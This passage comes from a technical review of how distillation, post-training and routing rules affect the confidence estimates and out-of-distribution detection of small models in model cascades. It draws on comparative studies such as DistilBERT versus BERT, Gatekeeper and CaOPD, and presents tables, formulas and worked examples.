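Post-training can also improve ranking if it rewards accurate confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested several training methods on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before this training, their AUROCs were 69.1%, 64.1% and 64.0%, so the smallest model ranked its answers best, although it was the least accurate. RLCR, a method that rewards calibrated confidence as well as correct answers, raised the AUROCs to 85.3%, 83.6% and 83.7%. This gain of 16 to 20 points was much larger than the differences between the models, which were at most about five points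 before the training and two after it. However, the comparison covers only mathematics and one training run at each size.

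## Distilled students compared with their teachers

A model's training method can affect its confidence more than its size does. For a cascade, the most important method is distillation, because developers often make the small model by distilling the large one. Few studies compare a student with both its teacher and the same small model trained without a teacher.

### Students compared with the same model trained alone

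Galil and colleagues made the most comparisons between a distilled model and an undistilled version of the same model. They also formed similar matched pairs for pretraining on ImageNet-21k and for adversarial training.

On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, distillation improved the detection of unfamiliar classes more than the other two methods did at most of the levels above 3. Pretraining helped more at levels 0 to 3. These gains are approximate because the two models in each pair were tested on different images at the same level.

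In their companion study, Galil and colleagues found that distillation also gave the largest improvements on familiar images, almost always raising the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Students improved in both AUROC and calibration even when their teachers were much worse on both measures, so they can't simply have copied good confidence estimates. In some cases the student was a pruned version of its teacher, with parts of the network removed. These students beat their teachers, while pruning without distillation brought no improvement. Teachers with a different architecture were generally more useful, because a model taught by a version of itself tended to improve on only one of the two measures.

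Galil and colleagues don't establish why distillation helps. A teacher's probabilities are less extreme than a 100% label, which may discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing can do the same without a teacher, but at least one recipe in their comparison, DeiT, already included it, so smoothing alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

### DistilBERT and BERT

A cascade needs the other comparison, between the student and its teacher. Barkley and colleagues' DINOv3 models are all students, but their tests did not include the teacher. The best-known pair for text is BERT Base and DistilBERT, which is about 40% smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues included both in their experiment on movie reviews:

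| Unfamiliar text | FAR95, DistilBERT | FAR95, BERT Base | AUROC, DistilBERT | AUROC, BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 39% | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| Photo captions (Multi30K) | 37% | 22% | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 43% | 32% | 83% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 38% | 28% | 86% | 92% |
| Translation data (WMT16) | 56% | 48% | 80% | 85% |
| Mean | 42.5% | 33.0% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

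DistilBERT did worse than its teacher, BERT Base, on every dataset by both measures. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar text, DistilBERT would wrongly flag about 425 of every 1,000 ordinary reviews, compared with 330 for BERT Base.

This comparison covers only one pair of classifiers, evaluated on five test sets, and repeating the fine-tuning might widen or narrow the gap. It also can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size, and the gap might even have been larger without distillation. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT only during pretraining, on general text. Both models were then fine-tuned on reviews with ordinary labels. A student trained to imitate BERT's finished review classifier could behave differently.

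DistilBERT also lost more accuracy than BERT under some shifts. After training on questions about CNN articles, it answered 45.0% of new CNN questions exactly right and 34.8% of questions about Daily Mail articles. BERT Base fell less, from 53.2% to 46.7%. On reviews of restaurants with a different cuisine from those in training, DistilBERT was about as accurate as BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that testing a compressed model only on familiar data can hide such drops in accuracy.

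### What the loss function leaves open

The usual method of distillation has the student match the teacher's probabilities and the true labels at the same time. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, uses the standard loss, which for $N$ training inputs is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha T^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_T^{\text{teacher}}(x_i)\,\|\,p_T^{\text{student}}(x_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(y_i,\,p^{\text{student}}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

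The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when the two are equal. The cross-entropy, CE, penalizes the student for giving the true label $y_i$ a low probability. The weight $\alpha$ is often high, and Abbasi sets it to 0.9.

The temperature $T$ divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose a teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "rabbit". At $T = 1$, the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, almost the same as the plain label "dog". At $T = 4$, they are 63%, 23% and 14%, so training pushes the student much harder to learn that this dog looks more like a cat than a rabbit. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

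Each term in the distillation loss is computed on a training input, so if those inputs are all cats and dogs, the student's output on a fox doesn't affect the loss. Suppose a teacher computes its log-odds for "dog" as $4u$, where $u$ is a feature of the ears, and a student computes them as $4v$, where $v$ is a feature of the snout. In the training data, $u$ and $v$ are both 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, so the student matches the teacher perfectly there. For a fox with $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 50%, which a threshold would flag, but the student gives it 98%.

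Extra data would fix this student, but extra capacity would not. The student could already represent the teacher's rule exactly, but nothing in its training favored that rule. The KL term doesn't require true labels, so an engineer could add unlabeled photographs of foxes and train the student to match the teacher's outputs on them. This works only for inputs that someone thought to collect.

### A skill passed on without examples

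Students sometimes acquire a teacher's handling of unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on each of three image datasets and distilled each network into a student with the same architecture. Each student's AUROC was similar to its teacher's on all the unfamiliar datasets.

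They then fine-tuned a teacher with outlier exposure, which shows a model examples of unfamiliar images and trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the labels. Its students saw only familiar images, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. One student had the teacher's architecture. The other was a DenseNet with 1.1 million parameters, half as many as the teacher. The figures are AUROCs:

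| Unfamiliar images | Teacher | Wide ResNet student | DenseNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 84.28% | 90.95% | 93.30% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 95.16% | 96.03% | 96.61% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.19% | 94.50% | 94.19% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The students equaled or beat the teacher on the first three sets and trailed it by at most 0.21 points on the others. Outlier exposure lowered the teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.63% to 75.58%, but the student avoided this loss and reached 76.80%. Lee and Cheon attribute the result to the small probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong labels, which outlier exposure changes even on familiar images.

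The experiment offers little evidence about near-OOD inputs, because digits, clothing and house numbers look very different from the in-distribution photographs, and the teacher had trained on images from Tiny ImageNet. Lee and Cheon also report no results for a DenseNet trained without a teacher, so some of the student's success may not come from distillation. Still, on these sets, a student half the size of its teacher was no worse at detection.

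### How closely students match their teachers

Students diverge from their teachers even on ordinary test data, not only in extreme cases like the example with ears and snouts. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that their predictions are often very different, even when the student has enough capacity to match the teacher exactly. In one test where both models were ResNet-56 networks trained on CIFAR-100, adding synthetic images to the distillation data brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered the student's accuracy on test images. When the teacher was much more accurate than the student, closer agreement and higher accuracy went together.

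Later studies differ on how much a student's performance depends on matching its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often student and teacher chose the same label. Agreement never reached 100%, but when training data were limited, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' reasoning more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity was only weakly related to the students' performance.

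A student should match its teacher best on ordinary test inputs, because they resemble the distillation data. If it differs from its teacher on these, an engineer has little reason to expect close agreement on unfamiliar inputs such as foxes. A student can also match its teacher's labels but differ in confidence, which matters for deferral. If the teacher gives "dog" 55% and the student gives it 99%, they agree on the label, but only the teacher's confidence would trigger a request for help.

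### One student, two teachers

Abbasi's 2026 experiment is unusual in comparing a student network both with its teacher and with the same network trained without a teacher. The task is to identify which web service a connection belongs to from the timing, direction and size of its encrypted packets. The classifiers were trained on 102 services. The near unknowns were eight services from categories seen in training, and the far unknowns were 11 services from search and social media, two categories absent from training.

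The student had about 101,000 parameters. One teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, 112 times as many as the student. The other was a single wider network of almost the same accuracy. With two equally accurate teachers, Abbasi could test whether a student had picked up its own teacher's habits or only the general effect of softer labels. If $S_A$ is the student of teacher $A$, $S_0$ is the same network trained without a teacher, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two models' scores for how unfamiliar each connection is, the measure of inheritance is

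$$\big[\rho(S_A, A) - \rho(S_A, B)\big] - \big[\rho(S_0, A) - \rho(S_0, B)\big]$$

The second bracket is needed because, even without distillation, every student's scores resembled the ensemble's more than the wide network's. For example, if the distilled student correlates at 0.80 with $A$ and 0.74 with $B$, and the undistilled one at 0.75 and 0.72, only 0.03 of the 0.06 preference comes from distillation.

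Abbasi registered ten hypotheses before computing any test results. The data supported two, contradicted three and left five unsupported. One of the supported hypotheses was that students' scores would shift toward those of their own teacher, but this happened only at a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy, the teacher's probabilities were almost the same as plain labels, and students inherited nothing specific to their teacher. A developer who tunes distillation for accuracy alone could therefore lose whatever the student might have inherited.

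In Abbasi's experiments, distilled students resembled their teacher but, with scores computed from the logits, detected unknown services no better than a student trained alone and corrected by temperature scaling, or one trained with label smoothing. The teacher ensemble had no advantage to pass on, since its AUROC with the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) was no higher than that of the small network trained alone.

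Results differed with a detector that used the networks' features. The ensemble's AUROC was 7.3 points higher than that of the small network trained alone, and the student distilled at a temperature of 4 recovered most of the difference. The larger model's features evidently contained distinctions that its logits did not use. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, recovered even more. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on other data. The label smoothing result also conflicts with Lee and Cheon, who found that smoothing worsened detection at every strength they tried. They used image classifiers and Abbasi used network traffic, but neither study establishes what explains the disagreement.

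The gap between the student and the ensemble narrowed over 35 weeks as web traffic changed, although Abbasi had expected it to widen. Measured by the energy score, the student overtook the ensemble after about three months in two of the three repetitions.

Some faults pass from teacher to student. Abbasi planted a shortcut in the training data, a feature that revealed the label, and let a teacher rely on it. A student trained on that teacher's probabilities became overconfident even though it never saw the feature. Small networks that did see the feature relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did, whether or not they had been distilled, so their size caused the greater reliance.

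These teachers are very small by current standards. Abbasi notes that the experiment cannot show what happens when the teacher has hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Passing on calibration deliberately

Ordinary distillation doesn't reliably produce a calibrated student. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) compared six teacher-student pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-100. The distilled student had a higher ECE than its teacher in five pairs. Compared with training the student without distillation, distillation lowered its ECE in five pairs and left it unchanged in the sixth, which fits Galil and colleagues' results. But on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, distillation slightly raised the student's ECE in all six comparisons.

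Their remedy gives the student a second source of training. The student learns from the teacher on ordinary images and, without the teacher, on altered ones. The altered images come from CutMix or from mixup, which blends two whole images. With mixup, the loss gives each label a weight in proportion to its share of the blend. The table shows the ECE of one pair, a ResNet teacher and a ShuffleNet student, on clean images and on four kinds of corruption that neither model trained on:

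| Images | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled | Distilled, with mixup | Distilled, with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.8% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Frost | 17.7% | 20.0% | 18.8% | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Snow | 12.8% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 17.6% | 22.4% | 18.3% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Motion blur | 14.0% | 21.2% | 17.5% | 4.9% | 12.7% |

In every row, ordinary distillation moved the student only part of the way toward its teacher's calibration. With mixup, the student was much better calibrated than the teacher, even on corrupted images. But the teacher was trained without mixup, and the comparison doesn't include a student trained with mixup and no teacher, so mixup may account for most of the improvement.

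A well-calibrated student can still be a poor detector. In the survey of ResNet-50 versions, the one trained with CutMix was much worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original. A pet-door model trained this way might have accurate confidence scores for a cat in the snow and still accept more foxes.

Another approach is to correct the teacher first. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 different teachers into two kinds of student. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. Their explanation treats an overconfident teacher's probabilities $p$ as a mixture of calibrated probabilities $p_{\text{cal}}$ and the plain label $y$:

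$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

If the loss gives the teacher a weight of $\lambda$, only $\lambda(1-k)$ of that weight adds information beyond the label. With $\lambda = 0.9$, this is 0.9 for a calibrated teacher ($k = 0$) and 0.18 for a very overconfident one ($k = 0.8$). In teacher-student pairs of similar architecture, softening the teacher's probabilities with temperature scaling raised the accuracy of students trained by standard distillation by 0.13 to 0.99 points. These results concern the student's accuracy, so they are compatible with Galil and colleagues' finding that a poorly calibrated teacher can still improve a student's confidence.

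Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, also found that distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration, and proposed a method that draws a region around the small model's probabilities, guaranteed to contain the large model's probabilities for most inputs. The system then chooses a compromise from within that region instead of using the small model's own probabilities. Like Shen's certified thresholds, this guarantee may not hold when the source of the inputs changes. The method also treats the large model as the reference, so it can't correct that model's overconfidence about foxes.

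### Distilled language and reasoning models

Few studies test whether a distilled language model detects unfamiliar inputs as well as its larger teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as largely untested. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) examines students under distribution shift, but it measures their task performance, not whether they detect the shift. Other recent experiments compare distillation methods or use a teacher that is no larger than the student.

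Two of these experiments cover text classification. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) presents a method that reshapes the uncertainty in the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. A small four-layer student trained this way on banking requests was better at rejecting requests from other datasets than students trained by standard distillation. The gains were largest on datasets covering many other domains, whose requests are easier to tell apart from banking requests than banking requests are from each other.

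In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teacher combines a language model's answers to several versions of a prompt. One student outputs ordinary softmax probabilities, and another outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a count of imaginary examples for each label. Softmax probabilities would be 50% for both counts of 1 and 1 and counts of 100 and 100, but the first pair indicates almost no evidence and the second indicates good evidence for an even split. With Amazon reviews as the familiar data, the Dirichlet student detected text from three other sources better than both the softmax student and the teacher. The paper attributes this to a side effect of the training or of the Dirichlet form, since the teacher lacked this ability.

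On-policy distillation is a common method for reasoning models, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies a target probability for each word. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. A teacher that can see the solution is almost certain of its answer, and the student learns to express the same certainty even though it won't have the solution after training.

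Their proposed correction, CaOPD, leaves the reasoning targets alone and replaces the confidence target with the student's own success rate. The student attempts question $x$ a total of $K$ times, a program marks each attempt $a_k$ as right (1) or wrong (0), and the target is the average:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

A student that solves a problem in three of eight attempts learns to state a confidence of 37.5%. The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for two existing distillation methods with and without this correction. Positive values indicate overconfidence.

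| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT, corrected | SDPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 | −11.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

Both models in Zhang and colleagues' study were less overconfident after distillation than before it, in every row of the results. Distillation raised their stated confidence each time, but it raised their accuracy more. The models were still badly overconfident afterward, but the results don't support the paper's claim that distillation causes severe overconfidence.

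The problem with the confidence target should also arise with a larger teacher. A teacher might solve a problem 95% of the time and its student only 60%. If the student learns to state the teacher's 95%, it will keep a problem it should have deferred.

A student's calibration may improve without closer imitation of its teacher. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changes the loss so that students place less probability on their most confident word choices. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, its students had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) and more accurate majority answers than students trained with the standard loss. Their word probabilities overlapped with the teacher's little or no more than those of the standard students.

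Small differences between a student and its teacher have more time to grow when the models act as agents over many steps. If a student makes the same choice as its teacher 98% of the time, and each different choice puts it on another path, only about 36% of its runs will still match the teacher's after 50 steps. In the other runs, the student faces situations the teacher would not have reached, where confidence estimates fitted to the teacher may be too high. On-policy distillation could reduce this problem by training students on the situations their own choices lead to, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found no test of whether it also improves their calibration.

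## How a cascade behaves when inputs change

A student's mistake does harm only if the cascade keeps it, so the outcome depends on the routing rule as well as on the models. Most cascades put a threshold $\tau$ on the student's confidence $s(x)$. If $h_S(x)$ is the student's answer and $h_L(x)$ is the stronger model's, the cascade returns

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} h_S(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ h_L(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

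Its error rate then has two parts:

$$P(\hat{y} \neq y) = \underbrace{P\big(s(x) \ge \tau,\; h_S(x) \neq y\big)}_{\text{the student wrongly keeps the input}} + \underbrace{P\big(s(x) < \tau,\; h_L(x) \neq y\big)}_{\text{the stronger model also fails}}$$

Suppose 100 foxes come to the pet door. The student confidently labels 30 of them "dog" and defers the other 70, and the remote model lets in 7 of those. The door opens for 37 foxes, and a perfect remote model would have stopped only 7 of them.

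### When deferral pays

Deferring an input helps only if the stronger model does better on it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best possible rule defers an input exactly when

$$P\big(h_L(x) = y \mid x\big) - P\big(h_S(x) = y \mid x\big) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the stronger model, measured in accuracy. Suppose $c$ is 0.05. On a blurry photograph, the student has a 50% chance of being right and the stronger model 52%, so the call isn't worth its cost. On a sharp photograph of a rare breed, the chances are 80% and 99%, so it is. A confidence threshold gets the order wrong, because it defers the blurry photograph first.

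A threshold on the student's confidence is still optimal if the stronger model's advantage grows as that confidence falls. This happens, for example, when the stronger model is equally likely to be right on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues violated this condition with a second model trained on all of ImageNet's dog pictures but few of its other pictures. The confidence threshold sent it many images without dogs, which it classified badly. A rule that also used the second model's confidence did better, but it had to run that model on every image, which loses the computation a cascade is meant to save.

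A stronger model is not better on every input, even with the same training data. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared five sizes of BERT. Two copies of BERT Base that differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning disagree on about 8% of inputs, so a single comparison between sizes would mostly measure noise. Zhong and colleagues therefore pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. On MNLI, BERT Large was about ten points more accurate than BERT Mini, but it was worse on at least 4% of the inputs.

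Wrong labels explain some of these cases. Zhong and colleagues checked inputs that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong, and judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% for other inputs. On the correctly labeled inputs in this group, deferring from Mini to Large would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. They found no pattern that would identify such inputs in advance.

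A confidence score can also be good at finding the student's mistakes and still be of little use to a cascade. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this. Let $U_S$ and $U_L$ be 1 when the student and the stronger model are right and 0 when they are wrong. For a cascade of two models, the accuracy gained over deferring at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

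$$\Gamma(U_S) - \Gamma(U_L), \qquad \Gamma(U) = \pi_U(1-\pi_U)\Big(\text{AUROC}(s, U) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

where $\pi_U$ is the model's accuracy. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time and the stronger model 80%, and the student's confidence ranks its own right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 80%. If that confidence is unrelated to whether the stronger model is right, the gain is 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2 points. If it predicts the stronger model's right answers equally well, the gain is only 2.4 points, because many of the deferred inputs are hard for both models.

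Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models on five benchmarks. The first model's confidence had an AUROC of 63% to 80%, and two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 points. In simulations with the AUROC held at 90%, the gain over random deferral fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU when the score depended more on difficulty shared by all the models. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain fell from 3.9 to −1.1 points, which is worse than deferring at random. Inputs that are new to both models are likely to have this shared difficulty.

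### Catching 95 unfamiliar inputs out of 100

On movie reviews, DistilBERT had a mean FAR95 of 42.5%, and its teacher, BERT Base, had 33.0%. Suppose a cascade receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and has to defer 95 of those 100. With DistilBERT as the detector, it also defers about 4,208 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. If DistilBERT detected unfamiliar inputs as well as BERT Base does, the cascade would defer about 3,267 familiar inputs. The weaker detection therefore leads to about 940 extra calls to the stronger model, and only about 2% of the deferred inputs are unfamiliar.

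Few operators would pay for a cascade that defers over 40% of its traffic to catch 1% of it. If they fix the number of deferrals instead, the same weakness appears as missed novelty. The number of misses depends on the full distribution of scores, but a simple model gives an idea. Assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce each FAR95:

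| Deferrals allowed, out of 10,000 | Unfamiliar inputs missed, FAR95 of 42.5% | Unfamiliar inputs missed, FAR95 of 33.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,362 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 22 |

With a budget of 1,000, the weaker detector misses eight more of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. The bill for the stronger model is the same with either detector, so the extra misses don't show up in the running costs. The real numbers are probably worse, because the bell curves imply AUROCs of 90% and 93%, while the measured ones were 83% and 88%, and most of that shortfall must occur at small deferral budgets.

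### Gatekeeper's training loss

A developer can also train the small model specifically to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a method called Gatekeeper. It starts from a small model that already performs the task and fine-tunes it with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{corr}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{incorr}}$$

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,h_S(x_i) = y_i} \text{CE}(p_i, y_i), \qquad L_{\text{incorr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,h_S(x_i) \neq y_i} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$$

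Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over labels for input $x_i$, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every label the same probability. When the model is right, the first term pushes its confidence up. When it is wrong, the second term pushes its probabilities toward an even split rather than toward the right answer. With two labels, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 0.64 to the second sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds only 0.02.

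Gatekeeper's main measure is deferral quality, which is 0 for random deferral and 1 for a rule that defers exactly the small model's mistakes. Suppose the small model is right on 70% of inputs, the large model is always right, and the cascade defers 20% of inputs. Random deferral then gives 76% accuracy and ideal deferral gives 90%, so a rule that reaches 83% achieves half the possible gain over random deferral. Deferral quality makes this comparison across all deferral rates.

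Rabanser and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models and models that combine images with text. A low $\alpha$, which puts most of the weight on the model's mistakes, gave the best deferral but made the small model less accurate overall, because it did worse on harder inputs. Prompting language models to be less confident or to answer "N" when unsure takes less compute, but it brought no meaningful improvement.

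Gatekeeper assumes the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes, which the BERT comparison contradicts. It also learns only from mistakes on the training data. If that data contains only cats and dogs, Gatekeeper can reduce the model's confidence on a dog that looks like a cat, but its loss includes no term for unfamiliar animals such as a fox. Rabanser and colleagues note that the loss resembles outlier exposure, which does train on unfamiliar examples.

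### Gatekeeper on degraded images

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested such a cascade with a simple convolutional network as the small model and a ResNet-18 as the large one. They trained both on clean CIFAR images, fine-tuned the small one with Gatekeeper, and fixed the confidence threshold at 0.7. They then tested the cascade on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and separately on 30-frame sequences in which an image gradually degrades.

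| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone before Gatekeeper, clean images | 75.2% | 35.7% |
| Large model alone, clean images | 94.1% | 77.1% |
| Cascade, clean images | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Cascade, noise, mildest to most severe | about 58% to 38% | about 46% to 10% |
| Cascade, weather effects, mildest to most severe | about 90% to 75% | about 68% to 42% |
| Cascade, gradual degradation | 80% to 85% | 51% to 59% |
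| Share deferred, clean images | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Share deferred, gradual degradation | 34% to 39% | 59% to 62% |

On CIFAR-10, noise cut deferral quality from 0.686 to 0.35. Deferring to the large model could still have helped a lot, since under the mildest noise it was right on 84% of images and the small model on 67%. Mitra and colleagues estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 points of accuracy under noise. That estimate is rough, because by their figures the cascade was less accurate than either of its models even under the mildest noise, which shouldn't happen when deferral is still better than random.

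Under the most severe noise on CIFAR-100, neither model classified more than about 10% of images correctly, so even perfect routing would have helped very little. Most errors on CIFAR-10 came from inputs that the small model wrongly kept, while most errors on CIFAR-100 came from inputs that the large model also got wrong.

Gradual degradation caused a less obvious failure. The small model deferred less often than on clean images, with the share of deferred images on CIFAR-10 falling from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The weaker model therefore gave more of the answers just as it was becoming less reliable. The cascade's predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, and with weather effects the rate of change fell by 67% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. An operator who took stability as a good sign would have thought the cascade was improving. A similar failure at the pet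 door would be a lens that slowly fogs over while the small model labels every frame "cat" and calls the remote model less and less.

With the chosen setting, $\alpha = 0.9$, Gatekeeper fine-tuning made little difference to routing on CIFAR-10, even on clean images, where deferral quality rose only from 0.674 to 0.686. With $\alpha = 0.1$, deferral quality rose to 0.861 but the cascade's accuracy dropped to 58.4%, so high deferral quality doesn't guarantee an accurate cascade at a fixed threshold.

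The reported energy savings are hard to accept. Mitra and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 the cascade produces a tenth of the large model's emissions and less than the small model does alone. But the cascade runs the small model on every image and the large one on almost 79% of them.

The experiment shows how a confidence threshold can fail, but it provides little evidence about pretraining or distillation because the small model was neither pretrained nor distilled. Every test image also belonged to a familiar class. A pretrained student would probably be better calibrated on such images, as Roschewitz and colleagues' results suggest, and might defer more of the degraded ones.

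### Language models and new kinds of question

For pretrained language models, the available tests are milder: the questions come from a new dataset or subject. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, used Llama 3.1 8B as the small model and GPT-5 as the large one, and compared signals for predicting whether the small model would answer correctly. The two signals that needed training learned from three datasets. Wu and colleagues tested every signal on those datasets and on others covering similar subjects. The figures are average AUROCs:

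| Signal | Same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to evaluate itself | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Agreement in meaning between several answers | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Margin between the top two options | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| Entropy of the output | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Largest logit | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Classifier on a separate model's text features | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Classifier on the small model's internal features | 68.7% | 65.5% |

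Most of the signals already performed close to chance on the original datasets, so the shift could not make them much worse. Bouchard got much better results, mostly from the probabilities of generated words, although both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and used questions from MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The near-chance results may therefore be partly due to how Wu and colleagues computed these signals. The best signal, a linear classifier on features from all the small model's layers, lost only about three points on the new datasets.

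Varied training data helped that classifier far more than extra complexity did. When it was trained only on general instructions, its AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 48.4%. Adding mathematics and academic questions to the training data raised this to 61.2% without worsening its results on general instructions.

Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the small model, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The classifier's AUROC was 64.8%, 69.2% and 73.6%, respectively, on the original datasets, and 59.4%, 67.1% and 66.2% on the new ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the 3-billion-parameter one disappeared on the new datasets, although these are single runs.

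Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, found more hopeful evidence that thresholds can carry over to new datasets. They tested eight small language models on 14 datasets, each time setting the thresholds on 13 and applying them to the remaining one. The trade-off between deferral and accuracy closely matched the one they got by setting thresholds on the remaining dataset itself, because each model's confidence scores had nearly the same distribution on every dataset.

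This result and Shen's finding that thresholds chosen on one set of questions allowed far too many errors on another can both hold, because Chuang and colleagues chose thresholds to defer a given share of questions, while Shen chose them to limit the error rate. If confidence is distributed the same way on easy and hard datasets, a threshold that defers 30% of questions on one will defer about 30% on the other, but the kept answers might be 90% right on the easy dataset and 60% right on the hard one. The stable distribution lets an operator predict the cost, but it also suggests that confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

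A router, which chooses a model before any model has answered, faces the same problem. In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained on science and engineering questions were between 0.4 and 5.7 points less accurate on humanities and social science questions than routers trained on all subjects. *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that a new domain, such as code, was harder for a router than a new dataset from a known domain. These losses can cancel the benefit of routing. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that two earlier routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on unseen tasks, while always using the largest model scored 64.5%. The paper's own router scored 66.1%. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on out-of-distribution questions when cost was ignored.

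### Resetting the threshold

The simplest remedy for missed deferrals is to choose a new threshold after the inputs change. This requires labeled examples from the new conditions, and until they are available the old threshold may be too strict or too lenient. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied thresholds certified on MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge. For its Qwen and Gemma models, the old threshold was so strict that it accepted no answers. In a cascade, every question would then go to the stronger model, which would prevent missed deferrals but eliminate the savings from using the weaker model. When the shift was between two sets of open-ended trivia questions, even examples from the new set did not produce a usable threshold.

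Changing the threshold also does not change how the images rank by score. If foxes score higher than many cats, no threshold can defer the foxes without also deferring those cats. When deferral quality drops by half, as it did on noisy CIFAR-10 images, a stricter threshold can recover accuracy only by sending many more images to the large model.

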